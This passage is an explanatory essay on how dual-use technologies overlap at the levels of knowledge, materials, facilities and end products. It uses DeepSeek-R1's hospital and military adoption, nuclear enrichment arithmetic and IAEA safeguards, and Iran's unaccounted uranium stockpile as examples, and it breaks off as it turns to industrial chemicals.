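# Levels of dual use: shared knowledge, materials, facilities and end products

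## What "dual use" can mean: knowledge, materials, facilities and end products

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends or, in a wider sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. The term comes from export control, where governments apply it to goods, software and know-how that have ordinary buyers but could also help a foreign army or a weapons program. Biologists and ethicists now also use it for research that could help or hurt people. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone is not very informative. Technologies differ in where their civilian and military uses overlap, and in how much work it takes to move from one use to the other.

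A power reactor and a nuclear warhead are different objects. The reactor keeps a chain reaction steady for years to make heat for electricity, while the warhead releases its energy in one explosion. Engineers cannot make a power station go off like a bomb by running it differently. The two overlap at earlier stages, in the physics and in the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel.

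Civilian and military users can run the same AI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone could download. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hospitals' online announcements to trace the model's first two months in Chinese medicine. Chongqing University Three Gorges Hospital ran a mid-sized version on its own machines to analyze diseases and recommend treatments. Xinqiao Hospital, which belongs to the Army Medical University, ran the same version for case analysis and office work. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports from procurement documents that the Chinese army is adopting DeepSeek, and that some of its experts want the model used at every stage from reconnaissance to command, while others remain skeptical.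 Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify all the tenders behind that account. A drone or command post needs many other parts, but it can use the same model file that a hospital downloaded.

### The four levels

The level of dual use is where civilian and military uses overlap, which can be in the knowledge, materials, facilities or end products. Civilian and military uses of the reactor and the language model overlap at different levels.

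Knowledge covers research results, methods and designs. The philosopher John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, gives the example of pest control. One way to kill gypsy moths is to spray bacteria as a fine aerosol, and the same technique could disperse anthrax, because the two bacteria are very similar. For materials, The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is occasionally used in cosmetics and microscopy and is also an ingredient in making mustard gas. A facility is a place of production, such as a factory that builds camera drones and could build armed ones. An end product is a finished item, such as a truck, which can carry groceries or soldiers.

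Conversion is everything that someone must change or add to turn the civilian version of such an item into the military one. The practical question is what conversion requires and how long it takes. The truck needs only a new driver and a new load. The drone factory needs a different design, a supply of munitions and some retooling. Thiodiglycol needs further chemical processing, and the product then needs a means of delivery. The spraying technique is further from a weapon, since its user would have to obtain the organism, the equipment and somewhere to work.

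Converting a civilian technology to military use therefore tends to take less work as the overlap moves from knowledge toward the end product. This is only a rule of thumb. A stock of highly enriched uranium is much closer to a bomb than a complete power reactor is, even though the uranium is a material and the reactor is an end product. Many technologies overlap at several levels at once, and for these, the shortest route to a weapon matters most.

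### The parts of an AI model

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines most of the terms needed to place AI on this scale. A modern AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It stores what it learns as weights, numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly against examples. Inference is running the finished model, as when a doctor types in a question and gets an answer. Both take compute, or computing power, which analysts measure as a number of chips, as operations per second, or as the total number of operations a job requires, abbreviated FLOP for "floating point operations."

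The compute needed for inference depends heavily on the size of the model. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, requires eight data-center chips and costs a hospital at least two million yuan a year. They list a version with 7 billion parameters as running on a single gaming graphics card, for 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. The smaller versions are made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and they lose some reasoning ability.

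DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the file of weights. Hospitals value this for privacy. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* explains that they can keep patient data in the building, whereas models like OpenAI's GPT typically run on the company's own cloud. Open weights also matter for dual use, because anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it through further training. Unlike taking uranium from a store, copying the file leaves the original intact. Model safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use and restricting access. Filters and access rules are part of the system around the model, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

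Published training methods belong to the knowledge level, and a deployed model is an end product. Chips and data centers roughly fit the materials and facilities levels, though people disagree about how well.

### Forge's definition by risk and threat

Forge was responding to another philosopher, David Resnik, who had complained that existing definitions of dual use were either too narrow to cover matters of real concern or too wide to make control manageable. Forge starts by separating three kinds of thing that can be dual use. Research is all the work of finding out how to do something, including running experiments and testing prototypes. Technology is the resulting know-how, in the form of plans, designs and blueprints. An artefact is the physical thing that people make with it.

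Dual use at one level does not always imply dual use at another. Research that yields a dual-use technology was dual-use research all along, even if nobody noticed at the time. But an artefact can be dual use when the knowledge behind it is not. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer that can also go into improvised bombs, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. The chemistry of making it is first-year university material, and details of the industrial process are so widely available that Forge sees no point in restricting them. Control is also harder to regain over knowledge than over materials. A dealer who sells fertilizer to the wrong buyer can refuse the next one, but nobody can take back the knowledge of how to make a weapon once it is out.

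Forge does not count everything that could be misused as dual use, because the category would be "unmanageably large" and no government could control what it contained. Scissors can stab people, and nails, batteries and mobile phones can all go into bombs. He calls an artefact dual use only where there is a threat, which means that some group intends the bad use and has some prospect of carrying it out. Threats vary with time and place. Forge notes that car bombings had become less likely in Northern Ireland than ten years earlier, and he assumes there is no such threat in Iceland. Scissors, he says, are dual use from the airport security check until the traveler walks out of baggage claim.

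Forge applies a different test to research, because often nobody has yet formed an intention to misuse it. He considers risk, the likelihood that someone will use the findings to design a weapon. Nuclear physics qualifies even though he thinks no group smaller than a state could build a nuclear weapon, because states are the actors whose access others want to restrict. His definition, which he calls provisional, combines the two tests. An item is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that it will be used to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that it will be used in an improvised one, as long as weapons were not its primary purpose. He does not specify how high the risk or how great the threat must be.

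This suits an official who has to decide what to license in a particular country in a particular year. It works less well for comparing technologies, because a drum of fertilizer changes status when a bombing campaign ends, even though the fertilizer is the same. The level of dual use and the steps of conversion depend mostly on the item itself, while threat and risk depend on who might want to carry out those steps and whether they could. A national weapons laboratory will complete them faster than a small group.

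Forge also has no separate categories for materials and facilities, which would both count as artefacts in his scheme, along with scissors. They need their own categories because controlling them requires such different methods. An inspector can weigh a material and check the total against the books, and the main worry is that some of it will go missing. A facility keeps producing, and its owner can change what it makes next month, so a correct stock count today gives only limited assurance. Forge also connects dual-use artefacts with improvised weapons and treats the components of weapons systems as a separate issue. Plutonium doesn't fit well in either group, since it can fuel a reactor or form the core of a purpose-built bomb. His final wording is probably broad enough to include plutonium, but the discussion leading up to it is about fertilizer and nails.

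Writers on biological weapons already draw these finer distinctions. In *Dual Use Threats*, Harris (2019) discusses separately the organisms of concern, the equipment for developing and producing them, and the facilities where this work is done, and finds that the range of all three is growing. Forge separates research from technology, but both can be placed at the level of knowledge, because someone who has either would still need materials and facilities to make a weapon.

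### Civilian and military, beneficial and harmful

Forge assumes that all weapons innovation is bad, even when friendly states do it in the name of national defense, and he acknowledges that he does not argue for this. On that assumption, "military" and "harmful" describe the same uses. Other writers on dual use often have only one contrast in mind, either military versus civilian or harmful versus beneficial. The choice matters because, without Forge's assumption, a military use need not be harmful.

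Arms control and export law rely on the contrast between civilian and military use. *Conceptualizing dual use* (Hähnel, 2024) quotes the European Union's 2021 export regulation, which covers items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. It also covers anything that could help with the design, development, production or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or of the means to deliver them. The contrast between beneficial and harmful use is more common in the life sciences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses it, defining dual-use science as work with beneficial applications that people could misuse to cause harm.

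The use of DeepSeek-R1 at the army's Xinqiao Hospital is military by the first contrast, because the user is a military institution, but beneficial by the second, because the work is medical, like the civilian hospital's. A fraudster who has the same model write fake messages from a bank is putting it to a civilian but harmful use. The Conversation gives older examples. It counts the method of sending data that underlies the internet as a good military use, because the method began as a way for military installations to communicate in a nuclear war. The spread of military equipment and tactics to police forces is a civilian use that many people object to.

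The third contrast in the same article is between offense and defense. From 1997 to 2000, American researchers in Project Clear Vision set out to recreate Soviet bomblets for spreading biological agents. The US government said the work was meant to protect Americans from attack, but critics could see it as a possible violation of the treaty that bans biological weapons.

An outsider can often tell whether a use is civilian or military by finding out who the user is, but this distinction leaves out crime and most terrorism. The distinction between beneficial and harmful uses includes them, but it requires a value judgment about every use, including national defense. The question about conversion works with either distinction, provided one specifies the end use.

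Hähnel also objects that exporters can learn from legal definitions which items count as dual use, but not what those items have in common. The lists are also never complete. When he wrote, the EU's list did not yet include AI technologies. He points out that if potential for harm were enough for an item to be listed, the list could extend to knives and computers.

Hähnel traces these disagreements to three views of what makes something dual use. Determinists look to the properties of the item, intentionalists to the purposes of the person using it, and social contextualists to the setting in which people develop, trade and use it. He favors the contextualist view but keeps elements of the other two. One of his examples suggests that the item's properties deserve more attention than they usually get. A pattern-recognition algorithm that selects military targets can in principle be adapted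 to identify cancer cells. How much adaptation such a switch takes is a technical matter, and it may be the most important thing to know for someone trying to prevent a cancer-detection algorithm from being adapted to select military targets.

### Distinguishability and integration

A government that is considering an arms control treaty has to know what its rival is actually doing with a technology, as well as what the rival could do. Political scientists use two measures for this problem. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It has four attributes, and the warships of the 1920s and 1930s illustrate them well:

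- **Physical characteristics.** Warships had large guns, heavy armor and advanced propulsion, which merchant ships lacked.
- **Development pathway.** Shipyards often built warships through special processes, while merchant ships came out in series, with simpler steelwork.
- **Deployment pattern.** Merchant ships worked the trade routes. A navy could disguise a warship as one of them, but only with alterations that made it a worse warship.
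- **Conversion speed.** No quick refit would make a freighter into a battleship, so other navies had time to notice the attempt.

Ships therefore score high, even though the yards that build them can serve both military and civilian customers. Many military drones, by contrast, look just like civilian ones, and disease organisms are too small to see. When the attributes point to different grades, the analyst has to decide which matters most, so a grade of "high" or "low" involves some judgment. Conversion speed alone does not determine the grade, since even slow work can escape notice inside a closed building.

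Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, meaning the cost of producing and fielding one more unit. Cheaper technologies tend to spread more widely. Aircraft have had many military and commercial roles for over a century, while nuclear technology has a few important uses and is very expensive. Integration can differ between the military and civilian sectors. Armies use artillery widely, but its main civilian use is triggering controlled avalanches. The reverse is true of chemical weapons, which only a few specialized military units ever handled, while the related civilian industry supplies much of the economy.

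When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look closely to find a treaty violation. High integration means that a close look also exposes unrelated weapons and trade secrets, which makes governments reluctant to let inspectors in. Political scientists have graded twenty-four kinds of armament on these two measures, and nuclear technology is low on both. Its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart, but its plants are largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so a state can open them to inspectors without revealing much else.

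## Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons

The low grade for distinguishability applies to the production of fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The fissile material in weapons is mainly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Anyone can tell a finished power station from a warhead, so whether civilian and military nuclear technology can be clearly separated depends on the level one looks at.

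Nuclear technology was developed first for weapons, and civilian uses followed after the Second World War. Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, a chapter of Harris's collection *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, says that the United States became the first country to run a reactor, enrich uranium and separate plutonium during the war, while trying to build the bomb. Even the American light-water reactor, which Chinese, French, Japanese and South Korean designs have since incorporated, began as government-sponsored work on submarine propulsion. Acton therefore describes nuclear technology as a military technology that also has peaceful uses.

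### The same physics

Reactors and bombs both get their energy from fission. When a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Designers of both need to know how neutrons travel through a material and how often they cause fission. Acton notes that computer codes for modeling a reactor core may be adaptable to weapons studies. Other weapons knowledge comes from conventional arms making, since the technology for shaping high explosives is also used for antitank munitions.

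Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons did not stay secret for long. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

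Robichaud attributes this mainly to politics. Most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. Alliances offered them protection without it, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, helped make restraint normal. But he also calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for weapons, and thinks computing power is probably the limiting factor for AI. The two explanations apply to different actors. Sweden, Canada and Australia all considered or pursued the bomb early on. Industrial countries like these could have built the necessary plants, so politics probably explains why they stopped. A terrorist group may want a bomb but lack the industry. Acton reports that scholars disagree about whether such a group could build a working bomb if it obtained enough material, but he thinks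 most would agree that it could not make the material itself.

Making the material also takes knowledge, which its owners have guarded more closely. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, designed the centrifuges that enrichment plants in the United States and France use. It supplies them as "black boxes" so that the operators never learn the classified details. But Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all built centrifuges from technology taken illicitly from Urenco. Acton estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, with or without stolen designs. Someone who has only a published bomb design still faces that expense. He expects a growing number of states to become able to develop the technology on their own.

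### Weapon-usable material in civilian hands

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which typically contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium starts at 20 percent, and Acton explains that anything above this level can sustain the uncontrolled chain reaction of a weapon. In practice, warhead builders want at least 80 percent. The 20 percent threshold is therefore cautious, because uranium enriched to just above it is not yet good bomb material.

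Plutonium forms in any reactor that contains uranium-238, as some of the uranium atoms absorb neutrons. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste and must be separated chemically, in a process called reprocessing, before it can be used in a weapon. Plutonium from power reactors has a different mix of isotopes from plutonium that states make for weapons, and experts have debated whether it could be used in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, treats all plutonium as weapon-usable unless it contains more than 80 percent of the isotope plutonium-238.

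Some users have weapon-usable material for reasons unrelated to explosives. Research reactors are small and need an intense supply of neutrons, so many were designed to use highly enriched fuel. The Tehran Research Reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), runs on uranium enriched to 20 percent and is used for training, research and irradiating materials. A neighboring facility was built to extract medical isotopes from materials irradiated in the reactor. Several governments are trying to get rid of such fuel. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, describes a plan to dilute Norway's remaining stock and a Belgian promise to minimize civilian use where technically and economically feasible. Of the countries it surveyed, only France, Germany and the United Kingdom voluntarily reported their civilian stocks to the IAEA in 2022.

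Naval reactors are harder to classify. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which lets a compact reactor operate for decades without refueling, and Russia has used highly enriched fuel in civilian icebreakers. A submarine reactor is military equipment, but the NPT does not forbid it because it is not a nuclear explosive. The standard inspection agreement allows a state to withdraw uranium from IAEA inspection while the uranium is fueling a submarine. At the materials level, then, civilian fuel can be suitable for a bomb, and a military use of uranium need not be explosive.

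### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

Most of the effort of enriching uranium to 90 percent for weapons goes into reaching the 4.5 percent used in reactor fuel. The industry measures this effort as separative work.

In a centrifuge plant, uranium in gas form spins at high speed, and the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall. One machine changes the mixture very little, so operators connect many of them. The plant separates its feed, natural uranium, into a product richer in uranium-235 and tails that are poorer in it. Separative work, measured in separative work units (SWU), is the amount of sorting the plant has done. It depends only on the amounts and concentrations of the feed, product and tails, so it can be used to compare plants with different machines.

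Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails in kilograms, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Uranium does not appear or vanish in the plant, so what goes in must come out:

F = P + W, and F·f = P·p + W·w

From this it follows that F = P × (p − w) / (f − w). The separative work is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V assigns a value to a mixture of two isotopes according to how well separated they are. The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope becomes purer. Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in.

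For 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent and natural uranium at 0.711 percent, the plant needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217 kilograms of tails. The work is then about 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

Now suppose that the plant stops at 4.5 percent on the way. The final kilogram will need 0.897 / 0.042, or about 21.4 kilograms of this material. Each kilogram of it costs 6.23 SWU, which makes about 133 SWU in all. The step from reactor fuel to weapon material takes the remaining 60. The same calculation for other levels gives this table:

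| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90% | SWU already spent | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5% (power reactor fuel) | 21.4 kg | 133 | 69% |
| 20% (some research reactors) | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 193 | 100% |

The second column shows why so much of the effort comes early. By the time the remaining material reaches 4.5 percent, the operator has removed about 197 of the 218 kilograms that entered the plant and has only about 20 more to remove.

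The table assumes that the operator leaves tails of 0.3 percent at every step, which saves uranium but takes more work. A state with plenty of reactor-grade uranium could instead leave tails of 1.5 percent in the last step. It would then use 29.5 kilograms of 4.5 percent uranium for each kilogram of weapon material, but the step would take 35 SWU instead of 60. A civilian stockpile therefore saves time because part of the enrichment work is already done and because a plentiful supply makes the rest faster.

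The scale of civilian demand matters as much as the enrichment percentages. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and enriching it to 4.5 percent takes about 125,000 SWU. The IAEA's benchmark quantity for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or just under 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce from natural uranium. An enrichment plant just big enough to supply one reactor could do the work for about 23 such quantities a year, so it is much larger than a country would need for only a few bombs. Making the first quantity from fuel-grade uranium would use about 600 kilograms of it, or 3 percent of one year's reload.

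Separative work does not measure the time engineers need to rearrange the plant for higher enrichment, the risk of detection, or the labor of turning enriched gas into metal and the metal into a working weapon. But it does show that civilian enrichment completes a substantial part of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

### Plants that serve both ends

At the facilities level, civilian and military uses overlap almost completely for enrichment. Reprocessing overlaps in the same way, since the separated plutonium can go into reactor fuel or a weapon. Acton calls enrichment vital to nuclear energy because most reactors need enriched fuel, whereas most states have chosen not to reprocess their spent fuel. France, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom were the notable exceptions when he wrote. A new reprocessing plant is therefore harder to justify as necessary for power generation than a new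 enrichment plant.

Few countries have enrichment or reprocessing plants. As of 2013, nine states ran both, five only enriched and one only reprocessed. At that time, 71 states and Taiwan held enough nuclear material to count as having significant nuclear activities. Most of them could buy fuel from another country's plant, so a government that wants to limit the spread of these facilities has few suppliers and buyers to deal with.

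Acton sorts government policy toward dual-use technology into three types. Under "develop and deny," a state builds the technology and refuses to share it, as the United States did with all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. Under "develop and disseminate," it sells the technology on conditions such as international inspection, which has been American policy on light-water reactors since the 1950s. Under "desist and discourage," it forgoes the technology and urges others to do the same, as the United States has done with reprocessing for most of the time since 1976. The level of dual use helps explain the pattern, because a buyer of an inspected reactor still lacks the plant that makes weapon material.

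New production methods can upset this arrangement. In 2009, GE Hitachi applied for a US license for a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers, using a process called Silex. The company boasted that the plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Acton points out that its smaller size and lower energy use might also make a secret plant of this kind harder to find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the license in 2012 and left nearly all questions about weapons to the executive branch, which ignored them. GE Hitachi commissioned an assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. When Acton wrote in 2016, the company had not decided whether to build the plant.

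Export officials use "dual use" in another sense, for items that have both nuclear and non-nuclear applications, even when the nuclear application is civilian. For example, certain pressure gauges can monitor a centrifuge plant or some other industrial process. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, keeps a list of such items alongside its list of specifically nuclear goods. Plutonium is also called dual use, but a stock of it is several steps closer to a bomb than a gauge is.

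### Why a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb

The overlap ends at the end product because of physics. In fuel enriched to 4.5 percent uranium-235, more than nine-tenths of the uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs or slows too many fast neutrons for them to sustain a chain reaction. A light-water reactor sustains one by surrounding the fuel with water, which slows the neutrons and makes them far more likely to split uranium-235. If the water boils away, the chain reaction slows and stops.

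Slowing the neutrons also takes time. In a light-water reactor, one generation of neutrons follows another after some tens of millionths of a second. In a bomb the interval is roughly a thousandth of that or less, because fast neutrons cause all the fissions. The number of neutrons must double about eighty times to split a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb this happens in under a millionth of a second, before the material has flown apart. A reactor that ran out of control would heat up, melt or burst long before it came close to this. At Chernobyl in 1986, a power surge destroyed the reactor and wrecked the building, but the core blew apart after releasing far less energy than even a small nuclear weapon would.

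Reactor control also depends on the fewer than one in a hundred fission neutrons that emerge late, some of them many seconds after the nucleus splits. Engineers design reactors so that the chain reaction cannot sustain itself without these late neutrons, which gives the control system time to respond. Bomb designs do not rely on them. A bomb also destroys itself when it explodes, so it cannot drive a generator.

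A reactor is an end product for the electricity company, but it also produces plutonium, and some designs are better suited than others to making weapon-grade plutonium. For this reason, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and other powers required Iran to redesign an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. To convert a power reactor to military use, a state would remove the spent fuel and reprocess it, without changing the reactor itself.

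### Peaceful nuclear explosions

For some decades, governments also took seriously the idea that nuclear explosives themselves had civilian uses. From the late 1950s, American engineers in Project Plowshare planned to use them to dig harbors and canals and to free natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union went further and set off more than a hundred explosions for civilian purposes, including putting out burning gas wells. Physicists at Los Alamos studied a power station that would run turbines on the heat from small bombs set off in an underground cavity, but nobody built one.

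Article V of the NPT promises states without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, under international observation and at a price that excludes the cost of research and development. The states with nuclear weapons would provide the service. The others could not own the explosives, because Article II forbids them to acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices," even for a declared peaceful purpose.

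India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a plutonium device underground in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes the test as something of a pivotal moment because it proved that a country aligned with neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could get the bomb. Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

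Other countries were alarmed because a peaceful nuclear explosive can become a weapon without any change to the part that produces the nuclear explosion. An excavation charge and a warhead may differ in size, packaging and fallout, and a bulky test device still needs work before an aircraft or missile can carry it. If India's claim of a peaceful purpose was sincere, the end product itself was fully dual use, and its stated purpose did not reassure other countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. It has not entered into force, but no state has carried out a declared peaceful explosion since the Soviet program ended in 1988.

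### Why states let the inspectors in

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) grade nuclear technology low on both distinguishability and integration. They focus on the capacity to produce fissile material and support the grade with declassified American documents. On physical characteristics, they quote a senior official who warned in 1955 that many countries could come to produce "large quantities of fissionable material equally useful for peaceful or military purposes." On the development pathway, they cite a 1957 intelligence estimate that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons program.

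The evidence on the other two attributes is similar. A 1963 estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program." In 1968 the State Department concluded that the countries with the most developed peaceful programs would be nearest to a bomb.

These documents record what American officials believed when many of them expected the bomb to spread much further than it did. Their warnings were too pessimistic about what governments would do, but the separative work figures support their technical point. The word "indistinguishable" needs qualification, because an inspector inside an enrichment plant can take a sample and measure the enrichment level, which a satellite photograph does not reveal. An American official made this point in 1967, arguing that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but that learning what went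 on inside usually required inspection.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that low integration makes such inspection tolerable. Inspectors who see everything in a fuel plant learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or war plans.

West Germany is the main test case. During the NPT negotiations in 1967, officials in Bonn worried privately that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against Western nuclear technology. They did not mention danger to military secrets outside the civilian nuclear program. They also saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb and would then have less reason to attack.

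This is good evidence that one exposed country made the calculation the theory predicts, but it is only one country, and part of the argument rests on what its officials did not say. Naval reactors may be a better test of the theory. An inspector aboard a submarine would see a great deal besides the fuel, and naval reactors are the one area where the standard agreement lets a state take its nuclear material out of inspection. States seem to have accepted intrusive inspection of stand-alone nuclear technology but avoided it when the technology is part of another military system.

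### Counting uranium and plutonium

IAEA safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Many doubted at first that such a system could work. In 1946 an American government study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that a ban on atomic weapons policed only by inspection offered no prospect of security. Acton thinks the report examined whether inspectors could prevent a state from building a bomb but overlooked the possibility that the risk of exposure could deter it. The United States changed course with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, and the NPT later obliged all members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the system covered 190 states by 2024,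 although in the five recognized nuclear powers and in India, Israel and Pakistan it applied only to particular facilities or materials.

The core of the system is material accounting, which works because uranium and plutonium do not disappear on their own. Each kilogram of 4.5 percent uranium starts as about 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium, which contain about 73 grams of uranium-235. The product takes 45 grams of this and the tails take 28. If inspectors find less, either a measurement is off or somebody has removed material. For a whole plant over a period of time, they calculate:

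missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Reactors are the exception because they consume uranium-235 and create plutonium. Inspectors at reactors can count and seal whole fuel assemblies and watch them with cameras.

In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the result is never exactly zero, because no instrument is perfect. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure its throughput to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. Inspectors also cannot measure everything, so they check samples. Acton stresses that they can offer statistical confidence, but not certainty, that nothing is missing.

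The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by the "significant quantity," which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The imaginary plant's uncertainty would equal ten significant quantities of plutonium. For low-enriched uranium the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because this material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. According to *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the figure is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, and it serves to set inspection goals. The center warns that it is commonly misread as the minimum a bomb requires. Some critics argue that the threshold is too high, because even a fairly unsophisticated state could make its first weapon with less.

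Accounting can only detect the diversion of material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators discovered a secret weapons program in Iraq that ordinary inspections had missed. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice. It is voluntary, and 140 states have accepted it, according to Robichaud in Asterisk. Acton writes that small, undeclared centrifuge plants probably remain the agency's hardest technical problem.

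IAEA safeguards also cannot stop a state from building a weapon. Acton repeats the common comparison to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock. An alarm is useful only if there is time to respond and someone is willing to do so. Because the NPT permits enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, a state can legally come very close to having a weapon, and the warning time shrinks as it enriches uranium further. North Korea is the clearest example of a failure to respond. The IAEA found it in violation of its obligations more than a decade before its first nuclear test in 2006, but other countries did not use that time effectively.

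### Iran's missing inventory

Iran's nuclear program combines most of these problems. The IAEA's last estimate of its stockpile is for 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States joined the attacks nine days later. The estimate was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of the latter was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and by the table above, 98 percent of the separative work was already done. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Associated Press (2025) that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Iran says that its program is peaceful.

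Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) explains that the IAEA's guidelines call for a monthly check on highly enriched uranium. Iran has not allowed one since the bombing. In June 2026, after further American and Israeli attacks that February, the IAEA reported that it could not give the size, composition or location of the stockpile. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent.

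A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is also unaccounted for. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reported the same month, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. They could check a finished reactor, but had no access to the enriched uranium or the plants that could enrich it to weapons grade.

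## Industrial chemicals and disease organisms

Some industrial chemicals and disease organisms can do harm as they are, whereas even uranium enriched to 60 percent is only an ingredient of a weapon. An inspector can know exactly which chemical or organism is present, and how much of it, without knowing whether it is a weapon.

### Chlorine and phosgene

Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and manufacturers use phosgene to make foams and plastics. Both gases are poisonous. The German army attacked with chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and phosgene, which both sides adopted soon afterward, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. The armies did not have to alter either chemical to use it as a weapon, only find a way to get the gas to the enemy.

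Vaynman and Volpe place chemicals on a spectrum from agents like the nerve gas sarin, which have hardly any peaceful use, to chlorine. In between are chemicals such as the solvent thiodiglycol, which industry buys for ordinary reasons but a weapons program could process into an agent. They rate chemical technology as a whole low on distinguishability. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colorless and odorless liquids, so telling them apart requires a sample. Much of the equipment in a chemical plant can make many products, and an observer outside the plant cannot see which one it is making.

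The civilian chemical industry makes well over 70,000 substances, so close inspection of chemical plants would expose far more unrelated business than inspection of uranium plants does.

### A ban defined by purpose

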